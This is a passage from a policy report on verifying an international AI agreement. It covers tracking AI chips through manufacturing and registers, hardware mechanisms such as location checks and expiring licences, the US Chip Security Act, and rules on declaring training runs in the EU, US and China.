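Inspectors could check these records against one another. A fab that hid some of its dies would still need memory for them, so the memory makers would deliver more than the declared chips could use. This check works only for chips with HBM. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise today's AI chips by their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiplying circuits, but accept that designs will change. For an unfamiliar accelerator with ordinary memory, inspectors would depend much more on the fab's own figures.

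Inspectors can partly check those figures because a fab's floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print the patterns, limit how many chips it can make (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). Under the INF Treaty of 1987, an American-Soviet ban on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving former missile plants. They cannot check chips this way because a chip's outward appearance, unlike a missile's, reveals little about what it can do.

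*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how responsibility for a chip would pass from the fab to its final owner. Inspectors would keep key machines in the fabs under continuous video. Packaging is spread over more sites than fabrication, so wafers and dies would need secure transport between sites. The most recent holder would be responsible for any missing batch. A directory would link each chip's serial number to its final owner, who would have to report any later sale or damage.

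The route is weakest after the sale, when chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds signs of the trade in customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

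Fewer chips than this would probably go missing under an agreement, since China would be helping to look for them. But a smuggler can make a false entry in a register as easily as on a customs form, so somebody still has to visit the buyer. Sellers' accounts are a poor substitute for a visit because they may name a company that never runs the chips. Epoch AI notes that chip companies record a sale on delivery to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker, and that installation can take weeks or months more.

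### Few firms, and China's own supply chain

Tracking is plausible because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and Koopmanschap and Barten write that no other company can match its scale in advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Scher and colleagues write that most AI chips come from one generation of TSMC's manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

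Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. Simpler fabs would start to matter if the agreement's threshold fell far enough, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres using their chips.

TSMC's importance also raises a diplomatic problem, since China claims Taiwan and is very unlikely to let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

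China is building a supply chain that bypasses most of these firms. In October 2026 Huawei's head, Eric Xu, said its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, although Huawei could not make enough even for Chinese customers, according to ServerNews' Russian report *Глава Huawei*. The following month, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company yet made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, though the memory maker CXMT had reportedly reached trial production. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it, so inspectors who wanted to count memory stacks would first have to identify the manufacturer.

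Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese-made HBM alone, the figure could stay around 1% until 2028, but the HBM shortage should ease as Chinese production grows towards 2030. The state-run Global Times is more optimistic, with Ma (2026) reporting in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that Huawei had brought its next Ascend processor forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

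Chip production equal to a few per cent of Nvidia's might not matter under a loose agreement, but it would matter a great deal under the MIRI draft, because the Huawei chips at Horinger could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in 3.5 hours. These chips would go untracked even if TSMC, the three memory makers and ASML cooperated. Chinese plants have no EUV machines, so tracking ASML's EUV deliveries would not reveal a new plant. China would have to open its own fabs and memory plants to foreign inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to stay concentrated for some years. They are probably right about the number of chips, but the number of governments that must cooperate has already grown.

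### The timetable in the MIRI draft

Articles V and VI of the MIRI draft set deadlines for carrying out these ideas. The Coalition Technical Body, the draft's counterpart to the IAEA's staff, would supervise the work.

- Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must find all its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers.
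- Each party must update its register at least every 90 days.
- Each party must give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad. The move needs the Technical Body's approval, and inspectors may watch it.
- A plant must stop making AI chips if the Technical Body cannot track its output, and may resume when adequate monitoring is in place.

The rule on transfers does the most to ensure that chips are declared before use. A register may be 90 days out of date, but a new chip cannot lawfully reach a data centre unless the Technical Body knew about the delivery two weeks earlier. The draft also counts broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, which makes it harder to sell good chips as scrap.

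Parties could normally sell chips to each other. To sell chipmaking equipment, they would need the consent of the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, because a country could build up its factories and then leave the agreement. Chips last only a few years, but a factory could keep making new ones.

Articles V to VII do not state that a new cluster must stay off until its monitoring works. Article VII requires operators to power down hardware if the Technical Body judges its methods inadequate, but a large cluster could break the ban within hours, before the Technical Body reaches that judgement. The drafters could fix this by requiring the Technical Body's written consent before anyone switches on a new cluster.

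For existing clusters, an appendix to the draft sets out a schedule that starts with the largest. Its dates closely follow the time each size of cluster needs to reach 10^24 FLOP:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Authorities should have it registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

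Day 1 is realistic only if governments have located the big sites beforehand, as the appendix assumes. Large data centres could stay where they are and have monitoring added. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into bigger facilities and use them remotely. Governments could buy these chips or offer the owners cheap electricity.

Article V gives parties 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but under the appendix's schedule, finding those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents would take up to two years. Nearly every large country would therefore probably be in breach of the article when the 120 days ended. The appendix's schedule would make a better legal deadline, although, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, a staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

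### What a register of chips would contain

Proposals for a chip register mostly agree that it should record serial numbers, owners and transfers. They differ on what else it should record and how inspectors would check it.

Shavit's directory is the simplest. An international consortium would keep it, individuals who bought a few chips could be exempt, and inspectors would confirm entries while examining randomly chosen chips for other reasons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes also recording where each chip is used and its declared purpose, and certified outside auditors would visit the large sites. The declared purpose is of doubtful value in a hardware register, because an owner can change what a chip is used for in minutes.

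Scher and Thiergart propose registering data centres as well as chips, including sites that have no AI chips but could later house them. The rule could apply to any site that draws more than 1 megawatt, roughly the power used by 1,000 H100s, which would cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites. This would take a lot of paperwork, but it would give inspectors a list of buildings where hidden chips might turn up. Scher and Thiergart think the chip and data-centre registers could each be running in less than a year.

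*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates registers as feasible in the near term and compares them to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count them exactly, whereas measurements of uranium have some error that can conceal a small loss.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably be enough, without counting every chip, because a frontier training run needs so many chips. The arithmetic supports this. If an operator has secretly sold one in ten of the chips registered at a site, an inspector who asks to see 30 chips, picked at random by serial number, has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If only one in a hundred is missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 for a similar chance.

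Sampling from the register cannot catch unregistered chips, because they have no entries to pick. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore also proposes random inspections of fabs, to look for unregistered production, and of data centres, to look for unregistered clusters.

### The chips already sold

An agreement would begin with a large stock of untracked chips. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. These figures are evidently in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total.

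Most of this stock would be easy to register. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million belong to everyone else, including smaller cloud companies and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

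The limit is very uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had overstated the holdings of these other owners by about a million H100-equivalents, because it had not subtracted Oracle's chips correctly. The error was as large as the hidden stock that Koopmanschap and Barten were trying to estimate. Tracing a chip to its buyer also does not prove that the buyer still has it.

If inspectors cannot account for a cluster from records, they have to find the building. This becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because smaller sites can do without cooling towers. A site of that size fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers makes such a small building stand out. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

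The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on a single satellite test by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His program missed four data centres, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, and the sample included none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Satellites might therefore be able to find sites well below that size.

Electricity records are of limited help in finding undeclared AI chips, because many kinds of sites use a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had converted it into a data centre.

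Wasil and colleagues mention that a government could also try to hide a cluster by building underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water, or putting the data centre inside a power plant. An owner with private generators would not appear in a utility's records. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the largest they could not rule out, would be difficult to conceal.

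### Would new production make the old stock unimportant?

An agreement might cover only new chips, because finding old ones is much harder than tracking new ones. The argument is that production is growing fast, so chips sold before the agreement will soon be a small part of the total. Shavit, whose system depends on features that many older chips lack, expects those chips to become gradually less important as hardware improves.

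Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Suppose a million H100-equivalents stay hidden while the world's stock grows from 20 million to 200 million. Their share falls from 5% to 0.5%, but together they could still perform 10^24 FLOP in 17 minutes. If they were split evenly among 100 secret sites, each site would need 28 hours to do the same. Scher and colleagues are right if the agreement sets a fixed cap on training. Share matters more if the parties mainly fear that a rival will overtake them, because a hidden cluster that was powerful in 2026 would soon fall behind new ones.

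Age also helps because chips gradually fail, so a hidden stock that nobody can add to will shrink. But better algorithms make the remaining chips more useful. If a third of the hidden chips broke down each year while the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold, the stock could still do twice as much each year as the year before. It would become harmless only if the parties also stopped algorithmic progress, as the MIRI draft tries to do.

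Developers could also use old chips to take a run on new ones past a compute limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points to recent methods that let different kinds of chips work on the same training run. A developer could declare a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP on monitored chips, just under the limit in the MIRI ban, and have 1,000 unregistered H100s contribute from elsewhere. If the slow connection caused no losses, the H100s would take the run past the limit in about 28 hours. The same paper argues that training across scattered sites wastes computing power and so requires more chips, which makes it hard to evade a register that includes a large fraction of the existing stock. A register of only new chips would be easier to evade in its first years, when most of the world's chips would still be old.

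## What could chips be built to report or refuse?

Tracking new chips and registering old ones both depend on honest owners and visiting inspectors. Chips could supply some of the information themselves if their makers build in an on-chip mechanism. This is a function in the hardware or firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device) that reports, limits or blocks some uses. Some mechanisms only report information, such as the chip's location, while others stop the chip from working unless a condition is met. An agreement that requires monitoring before first use needs either chips that stay locked until monitoring begins or inspectors who can keep the power off until the first report arrives.

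### Timing a signal to locate a chip

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server whose position inspectors know. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature, which proves which chip answered. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and this signal has to go there and back. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance from the server is therefore at most

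*d* = 300 × *t* ÷ 2 = 150 × *t* kilometres

Suppose a buyer declares a chip in Singapore, and the chip answers a server there in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server, because its signal can't travel faster than light. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer, and in practice about 20, because light in optical fibre travels at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

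A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. Network detours and signing time lengthen the round trip, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the radius. A chip that replies after 20 milliseconds could be in Singapore on a poor connection, or anywhere else within 3,000 kilometres, including southern China. Inspectors would have to measure again from other servers or visit.

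The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published an early paper on the method, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The paper aimed only to show that a chip is not in a restricted country, which is enough for export controls. On 1 October 2026 the United States arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers whose shipping papers listed Malaysia and Singapore as destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). A timed check could have exposed such a shipment once the chips were running and connected.

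Verifying an AI agreement is harder, because a hidden cluster would probably be in the same country as the declared ones. To distinguish a declared building from an undeclared one a kilometre or two away, inspectors would need a server on the site and a reply from the chip within about 10 microseconds, less time than a chip normally needs to produce a signature. Location checks could show that a chip has left the country, but someone would still have to search for chips hidden inside it.

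In September 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged timed checks and physical inspections to be the two best ways to verify a chip's location. It found timed checks more cost-effective and recommended adding a small number of inspections. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that video tours guided by an auditor are cheaper than visits but easier to stage.

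### Signed reports of identity and firmware

The secret key that identifies a chip in a location check can also vouch for its firmware:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and gives inspectors the matching public key, which they can use to check signatures but not to make them.
2. When the chip starts, a function called secure boot loads only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.
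3. The chip computes a short code from the firmware, which would come out differently if anyone had changed the firmware, and signs it together with a random number from the inspectors.
4. The inspectors check the signature against their register of chips and the code against the approved version.

Inspectors could do all this during installation, before any training. They would learn that the chip is one they have registered and that it runs approved firmware, but nothing about what its owner will do with it. Baker and colleagues note that some versions of these features are already common because they also protect customers against hackers. Inspectors would need much more than these features to identify the code, model and data in a training run if the operator tried to disguise them, and Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. Each side would also have to trust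 the other's chipmakers.

Scher and Thiergart identify protecting the chip's secret key as the main security problem for location checks, since anyone who copied the key could respond in the chip's place from another location. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by measurable traits of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A register would need similar accuracy across millions of chips and after several years of wear.

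### Licences that run out

A manufacturer could also ship every chip locked. The owner would declare the chip and receive a licence, a small signed file naming the chip and the amount of computing it may do. The chip would check the signature, unlock and run until it had used up its allowance, then stop until the owner obtained another licence. This is called offline licensing because the owner can carry the file to the chip by hand, so the chip never has to connect to the internet.

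Offline licensing would enforce declaration before first use, since an undeclared chip would not run. During use, it would show how much a chip had computed but not what the computation was for. It would also limit how much computing a state could do after leaving the agreement. If 10,000 H100s each held a 90-day allowance when their government withdrew, they could finish 77 training runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP before they stopped. An allowance short enough to prevent even one such run could last little more than a day, and an ordinary fault in the licensing office could then shut down commercial data centres.

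Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, planned in 2025 to require that chips not start without a valid licence, according to the Bangkok Post's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that he said in November 2026 he would introduce a bill the following year requiring each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

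### Limits on links between chips

Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little besides text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate with each other at full speed but restricting the group's connection to anything outside it.

If the group generates 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, at four bytes each, its output is about 0.4 megabytes per second. One full exchange of updates for a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 20 gigabytes, which would take about 14 hours over a link of that speed. Ordinary training needs an exchange at each of many thousands of steps. Methods like the one behind INTELLECT-1 need far fewer exchanges, so the limit would become less effective as those methods improved.

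The limit also does not stop the group from training alone. At 50% utilisation, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in three months, so under the MIRI draft the groups would have to be much smaller. The same group would need 25 years to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would be enough and that inspectors would not need to see code. Inspectors could check the cabling before the chips were switched on, but would have to keep watching in case the operator added a faster link.

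### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Licences and link limits each enforce one rule that the designers chose in advance. James Petrie and colleagues (2025) propose a more general device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It would place a secure processor next to the AI chip inside an enclosure. In one version, the enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared computation and control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. Inspectors could receive the result of the comparison without seeing the model or the data.

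The rules would be software, so the parties could replace them without replacing the hardware. If developers invented an unforeseen training method, the parties could send a new rule to every installed device as soon as they agreed on it. With a new treaty annex, inspectors would still have to find a way to check compliance. The processor could also keep a new chip locked until it held the current rules. FlexHEG could therefore combine most of the other mechanisms, but it would have to withstand attacks by states that physically possess the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

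| Mechanism | What it could show or enforce before first use | What it could show only during use |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | The chip is near its declared site, once it has power and a connection | It is still there |
| Signed report | It is a registered chip with approved firmware | Which software it has loaded |
| Expiring licence | Its owner has declared it, because it will not run otherwise | How much it has computed |
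| Limit on links | It can exchange data quickly only within a small group | Nobody has added a faster link |
| FlexHEG | It holds the rules that the parties have agreed | Its work matches the declaration |

### Barring unapproved designs from sale

An agreement could require every new AI chip to have a mechanism that inspectors approve before the chip is sold. This would cover unlisted designs, so the maker of the optical accelerator could not start selling it without approval while the parties updated their annex. Manufacturers would have to approach the inspectors while a chip was still in development, because adding a secure processor to a finished design is expensive.

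The rule would have to cover installation as well as sale, because Google designs AI chips for its own data centres and could put a new one to use without selling it. It would still be hard to define an AI chip. A presumption like the American one for foundries would make this easier, but it would mean reviewing many harmless designs.

Approving a chip design would do little good unless inspectors could verify that the chips on sale matched it. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a chip's physical layout and comparing it with the published description, but they list this as another open problem. Until someone solves it, the United States would have to rely on Huawei's description of its Ascend chips, and China on Nvidia's description of its own.

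### Chips that are already in use

A rule for new designs leaves out chips already sold, though some of these can run location checks after a software update. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of such checks on H100s, which Nvidia launched in 2022. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, Nvidia planned its own version for the later Blackwell generation and was studying support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

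For chips without suitable security features, Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a separate processor. Inspectors can also monitor chips from outside with devices that record network traffic or power draw. Baker and colleagues think owners could fit some of these devices to insecure chips, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip, and some chips may need replacing. Until then, inspectors could count chips and install cameras, which Scher and Thiergart consider possible immediately.

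Licences are much harder to add to chips already in use. Such a chip will keep running without a licence unless its owner installs new firmware and cannot return to the old version. An owner who is hiding chips will not install the firmware, so retrofitting only improves control over declared chips.

### What companies have built so far

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated in 2024 that mechanisms able to withstand covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress by late 2025. If serious work had hardly begun by then, the two to five years would start only when it does begin.

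Location checks have since advanced fastest. In December 2025 news emerged that Nvidia had privately demonstrated an optional feature that checked a chip's location using signed reports and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require some overseas cloud companies specialising in AI to use the resulting tool, Fleet Intelligence, so that during US government audits it could verify which chips they had and where the chips were. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, perhaps 1% of the world's stock by computing capacity. Nvidia will also check sites after delivery. It has not disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines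 attached*.

Fleet Intelligence shows that such checks can work at commercial scale with customers who want to keep buying from Nvidia. It is a weaker test of whether the checks can withstand a government that has the chips and wants to deceive the other side. The announcement covered only reporting, not licences, link limits or FlexHEG.

### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require a limited form of monitoring for exported chips. BIS had already included a similar requirement in its AI Diffusion Rule, which it then decided not to enforce. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes how BIS made one type of export authorisation under the rule depend on verifying that chips had stayed in the intended country, and named timed checks as one method.

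Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its first version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. This would have been a pre-installation rule, but only for chips leaving the United States. The department would also have had to study ways to verify what chips were computing and to alter illegally acquired chips.

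The committee that handled the bill approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, as The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records. The text offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is looser. It no longer orders the two studies, gives the Commerce Department a year instead of 180 days, and accepts several alternatives:

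- regular audits at the buyer's site
- regular statements by an American or other trusted company that it still has all its chips
- timed location checks using software or firmware
- other methods that the Commerce Department finds reliable

An exporter might therefore comply without any on-chip mechanism. The text also rules out any requirement to change chips physically for location checks or to include a kill switch, which would let someone else disable a chip. It exempts all chips inside the United States, and the Commerce Department could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. The requirements extend to products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those on the current export-control lists, and a similar clause would be useful in an AI agreement.

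Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits are only "periodic" and argues that surprise visits would be better, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can arrange for the right chips to be there. Rehman also finds the deadlines too long. If the June text became law in December 2026, the first requirements would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not be due until about the end of 2030.

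By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that House and Senate leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include it, with minimal changes, in the final defence bill. They had not yet released the text, and Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, still had to pass this one.

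### Objections about feasibility, backdoors and remote shut-off

Nvidia had long said publicly that it could not track chips after selling them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress that the bill's requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply, but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia now requires location checks of some customers, so it can hardly claim that they are impossible.

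Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that owners could disguise a chip's location by routing its messages through intermediaries. This would work against a system that trusted network addresses. If the system instead timed the chip's replies, a detour would add delay and make the chip look farther away, so the objection applies only if somebody has copied the chip's secret key. Hiding a large site would also require compromising many keys. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are weaker than tamper-proof hardware, but points out that a large smuggled data centre would have to falsify the locations of many thousands of chips. Hoefer makes a stronger point in observing that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it.

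Other critics worry about the security of honest customers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory checks could give attackers a new way in. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that poorly designed rules could erode trust in American chips. Industry executives expect to lose sales and see Chinese competitors gain, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The CAIS Action Fund, an American AI safety advocacy group, replies that chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use, and that a location check would add little to that data.

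The reply is reasonable for reporting but not for licences. A flaw in a location check might reveal where a chip is, but a stolen licensing key or a hostile licensing office could stop data centres in many countries at once. Nvidia has rejected all such features with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." China's main cybersecurity regulator has asked the company whether location features could serve as backdoors, or hidden ways into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies.

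Under an agreement between the United States and China, each government would have the same suspicion of the other. If a licence needed both governments' signatures, each could shut down the other's data centres. If it needed only one, each could license its own chips for anything. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Alternatively, licences could renew automatically unless a set majority objected. But a chip could then keep working until enough parties objected, and states would have to trust that no government had kept a private way to switch chips off. Governments would find it far easier to accept mechanisms that only report, though inspectors would have to act on the reports within hours at the largest sites.

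## Must a training run be declared before it starts?

Inspectors could use on-chip mechanisms to confirm that a registered chip is at its declared site and runs approved firmware. But the same chip can do permitted work one day and be used in a forbidden training run the next, so an agreement also needs rules for training runs. As of December 2026, the United States, China and the European Union do not require developers to get permission before training a model. The EU comes closest to requiring advance notice, but its notification deadline can fall after training has finished.

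### The European Union's two-week clock

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under Article 51, such a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, without delay and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition or it becomes known that it will. The developer may argue in its notice that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission fine violations from August 2026.

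The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a regulation it adopts itself under powers the Act gives it. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. This is quicker than the 18 months that shipping amendments need, and no government has to ratify the change. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

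The words "becomes known" affect the timing of notification more than the two-week limit does. According to the Act's preamble, developers set compute aside in advance and so can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer should estimate total compute to within 30% before the main pre-training run begins. A company that openly plans to pass the threshold would therefore usually have to notify the Commission around the start of training.

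The notification deadline works much less well when a company decides late or admits its plans late. For example, training a model with 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents takes only about 12 days.

| When the developer knows that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP | Last day for notice | State of the run on that day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the start | 16 days before the start | Not yet begun |
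| 7 days before the start | Day 7 | More than half done |
| The day it starts | Day 14 | Finished two days earlier |
| The day it crosses the threshold | Day 26 | Finished two weeks earlier |

Any cluster larger than about 8,400 H100-equivalents can complete a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within two weeks. Colossus 2, at its projected size of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could complete about 130 such runs in that time, or a single run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

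Only the developer can say when it knew, so it can largely choose which row of the table applies. The IAEA had the same problem when it tried to establish when Iran decided to build the plant near Qom. An agreement could avoid this by setting the deadline relative to an event that inspectors can observe, such as requiring notice 14 days before the first chip starts on the run. Developers could easily meet such a deadline because they plan large runs months ahead. Anthropic, for example, postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

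The EU needed an early deadline less than an arms-control agreement would. The AI Act's duties apply to companies that place models on the European market, and the Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes. A notice that arrives two weeks late still reaches the Commission before most customers have the model. But the notice does not give the Commission power to refuse the run, and a government secretly training a model for its own use would not have to give notice.

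### American and Chinese rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which was in force for about fifteen months, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report ongoing and planned training of models using more than 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster above 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers, also had to report its location and capacity.

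In September 2024 BIS, the department's export-control bureau, proposed quarterly reports on activities that a company planned for the next six months. These reports would have given advance notice of most large projects, but not of a run that a company decided on and finished between two reports. Such a run was possible because a cluster at the order's threshold could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. BIS never completed the rule. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

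Most federal measures on AI models since then have been voluntary and deal mainly with models that companies have already trained. In May 2026 the government agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models, which officials wanted to understand before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). An order Trump signed in June led to a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *white house silent on public release of its ai framework*. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord covers training as well as release but creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating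 ambition*, sums up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves".

Compulsory approval looks unlikely under Trump. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #176 Part 2*, quotes Trump's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, as ruling out a formal licensing regime. The same administration had used emergency powers to hold up the release of the most advanced models, although it had no rule about training them.

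The states have gone further than the federal government, but with laws focused on transparency. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. They require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. California's law applies to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, including those that have only begun training one. A company may therefore have to publish its safety framework before the model is finished, but it does not have to announce the training run.

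China's binding rules apply to services. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the main question is whether a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If it does, it may have to pass a security assessment and file with regulators before launch. Regulators may also inspect the training data, its labelling and the algorithms. A company that trains a model but never offers it to the public would not have to file. Zhao adds that releasing a model's parameters for anyone to download may not clearly count as a public service. In its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a national standards committee asks developers to check safety during training, but this is only guidance.

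Neither the United States nor China has a routine way of learning about a training run before it starts, though Chinese regulators have the stronger right to examine afterward how a company trained its model. An agreement between the two countries could therefore borrow little from the domestic law of either.

### Approval before training

Article IV of the MIRI draft requires much more than notice. American and Chinese inspectors must give written approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and either inspector can refuse or demand changes. They must also check that the developer's code uses only methods on a whitelist kept by the Coalition Technical Body. This gives the draft some control over new training methods, because a technique that nobody foresaw is forbidden above 10^22 FLOP until the Technical Body adds it to the list.

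Inspectors would see the training data under supervision, with a log of who looked at what, and could not take away any storage devices. Once the run began, they could ask for checkpoints (copies of the unfinished model), and the Technical Body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The Technical Body could also exempt whole fields, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and let their runs exceed 10^24 FLOP under its oversight.

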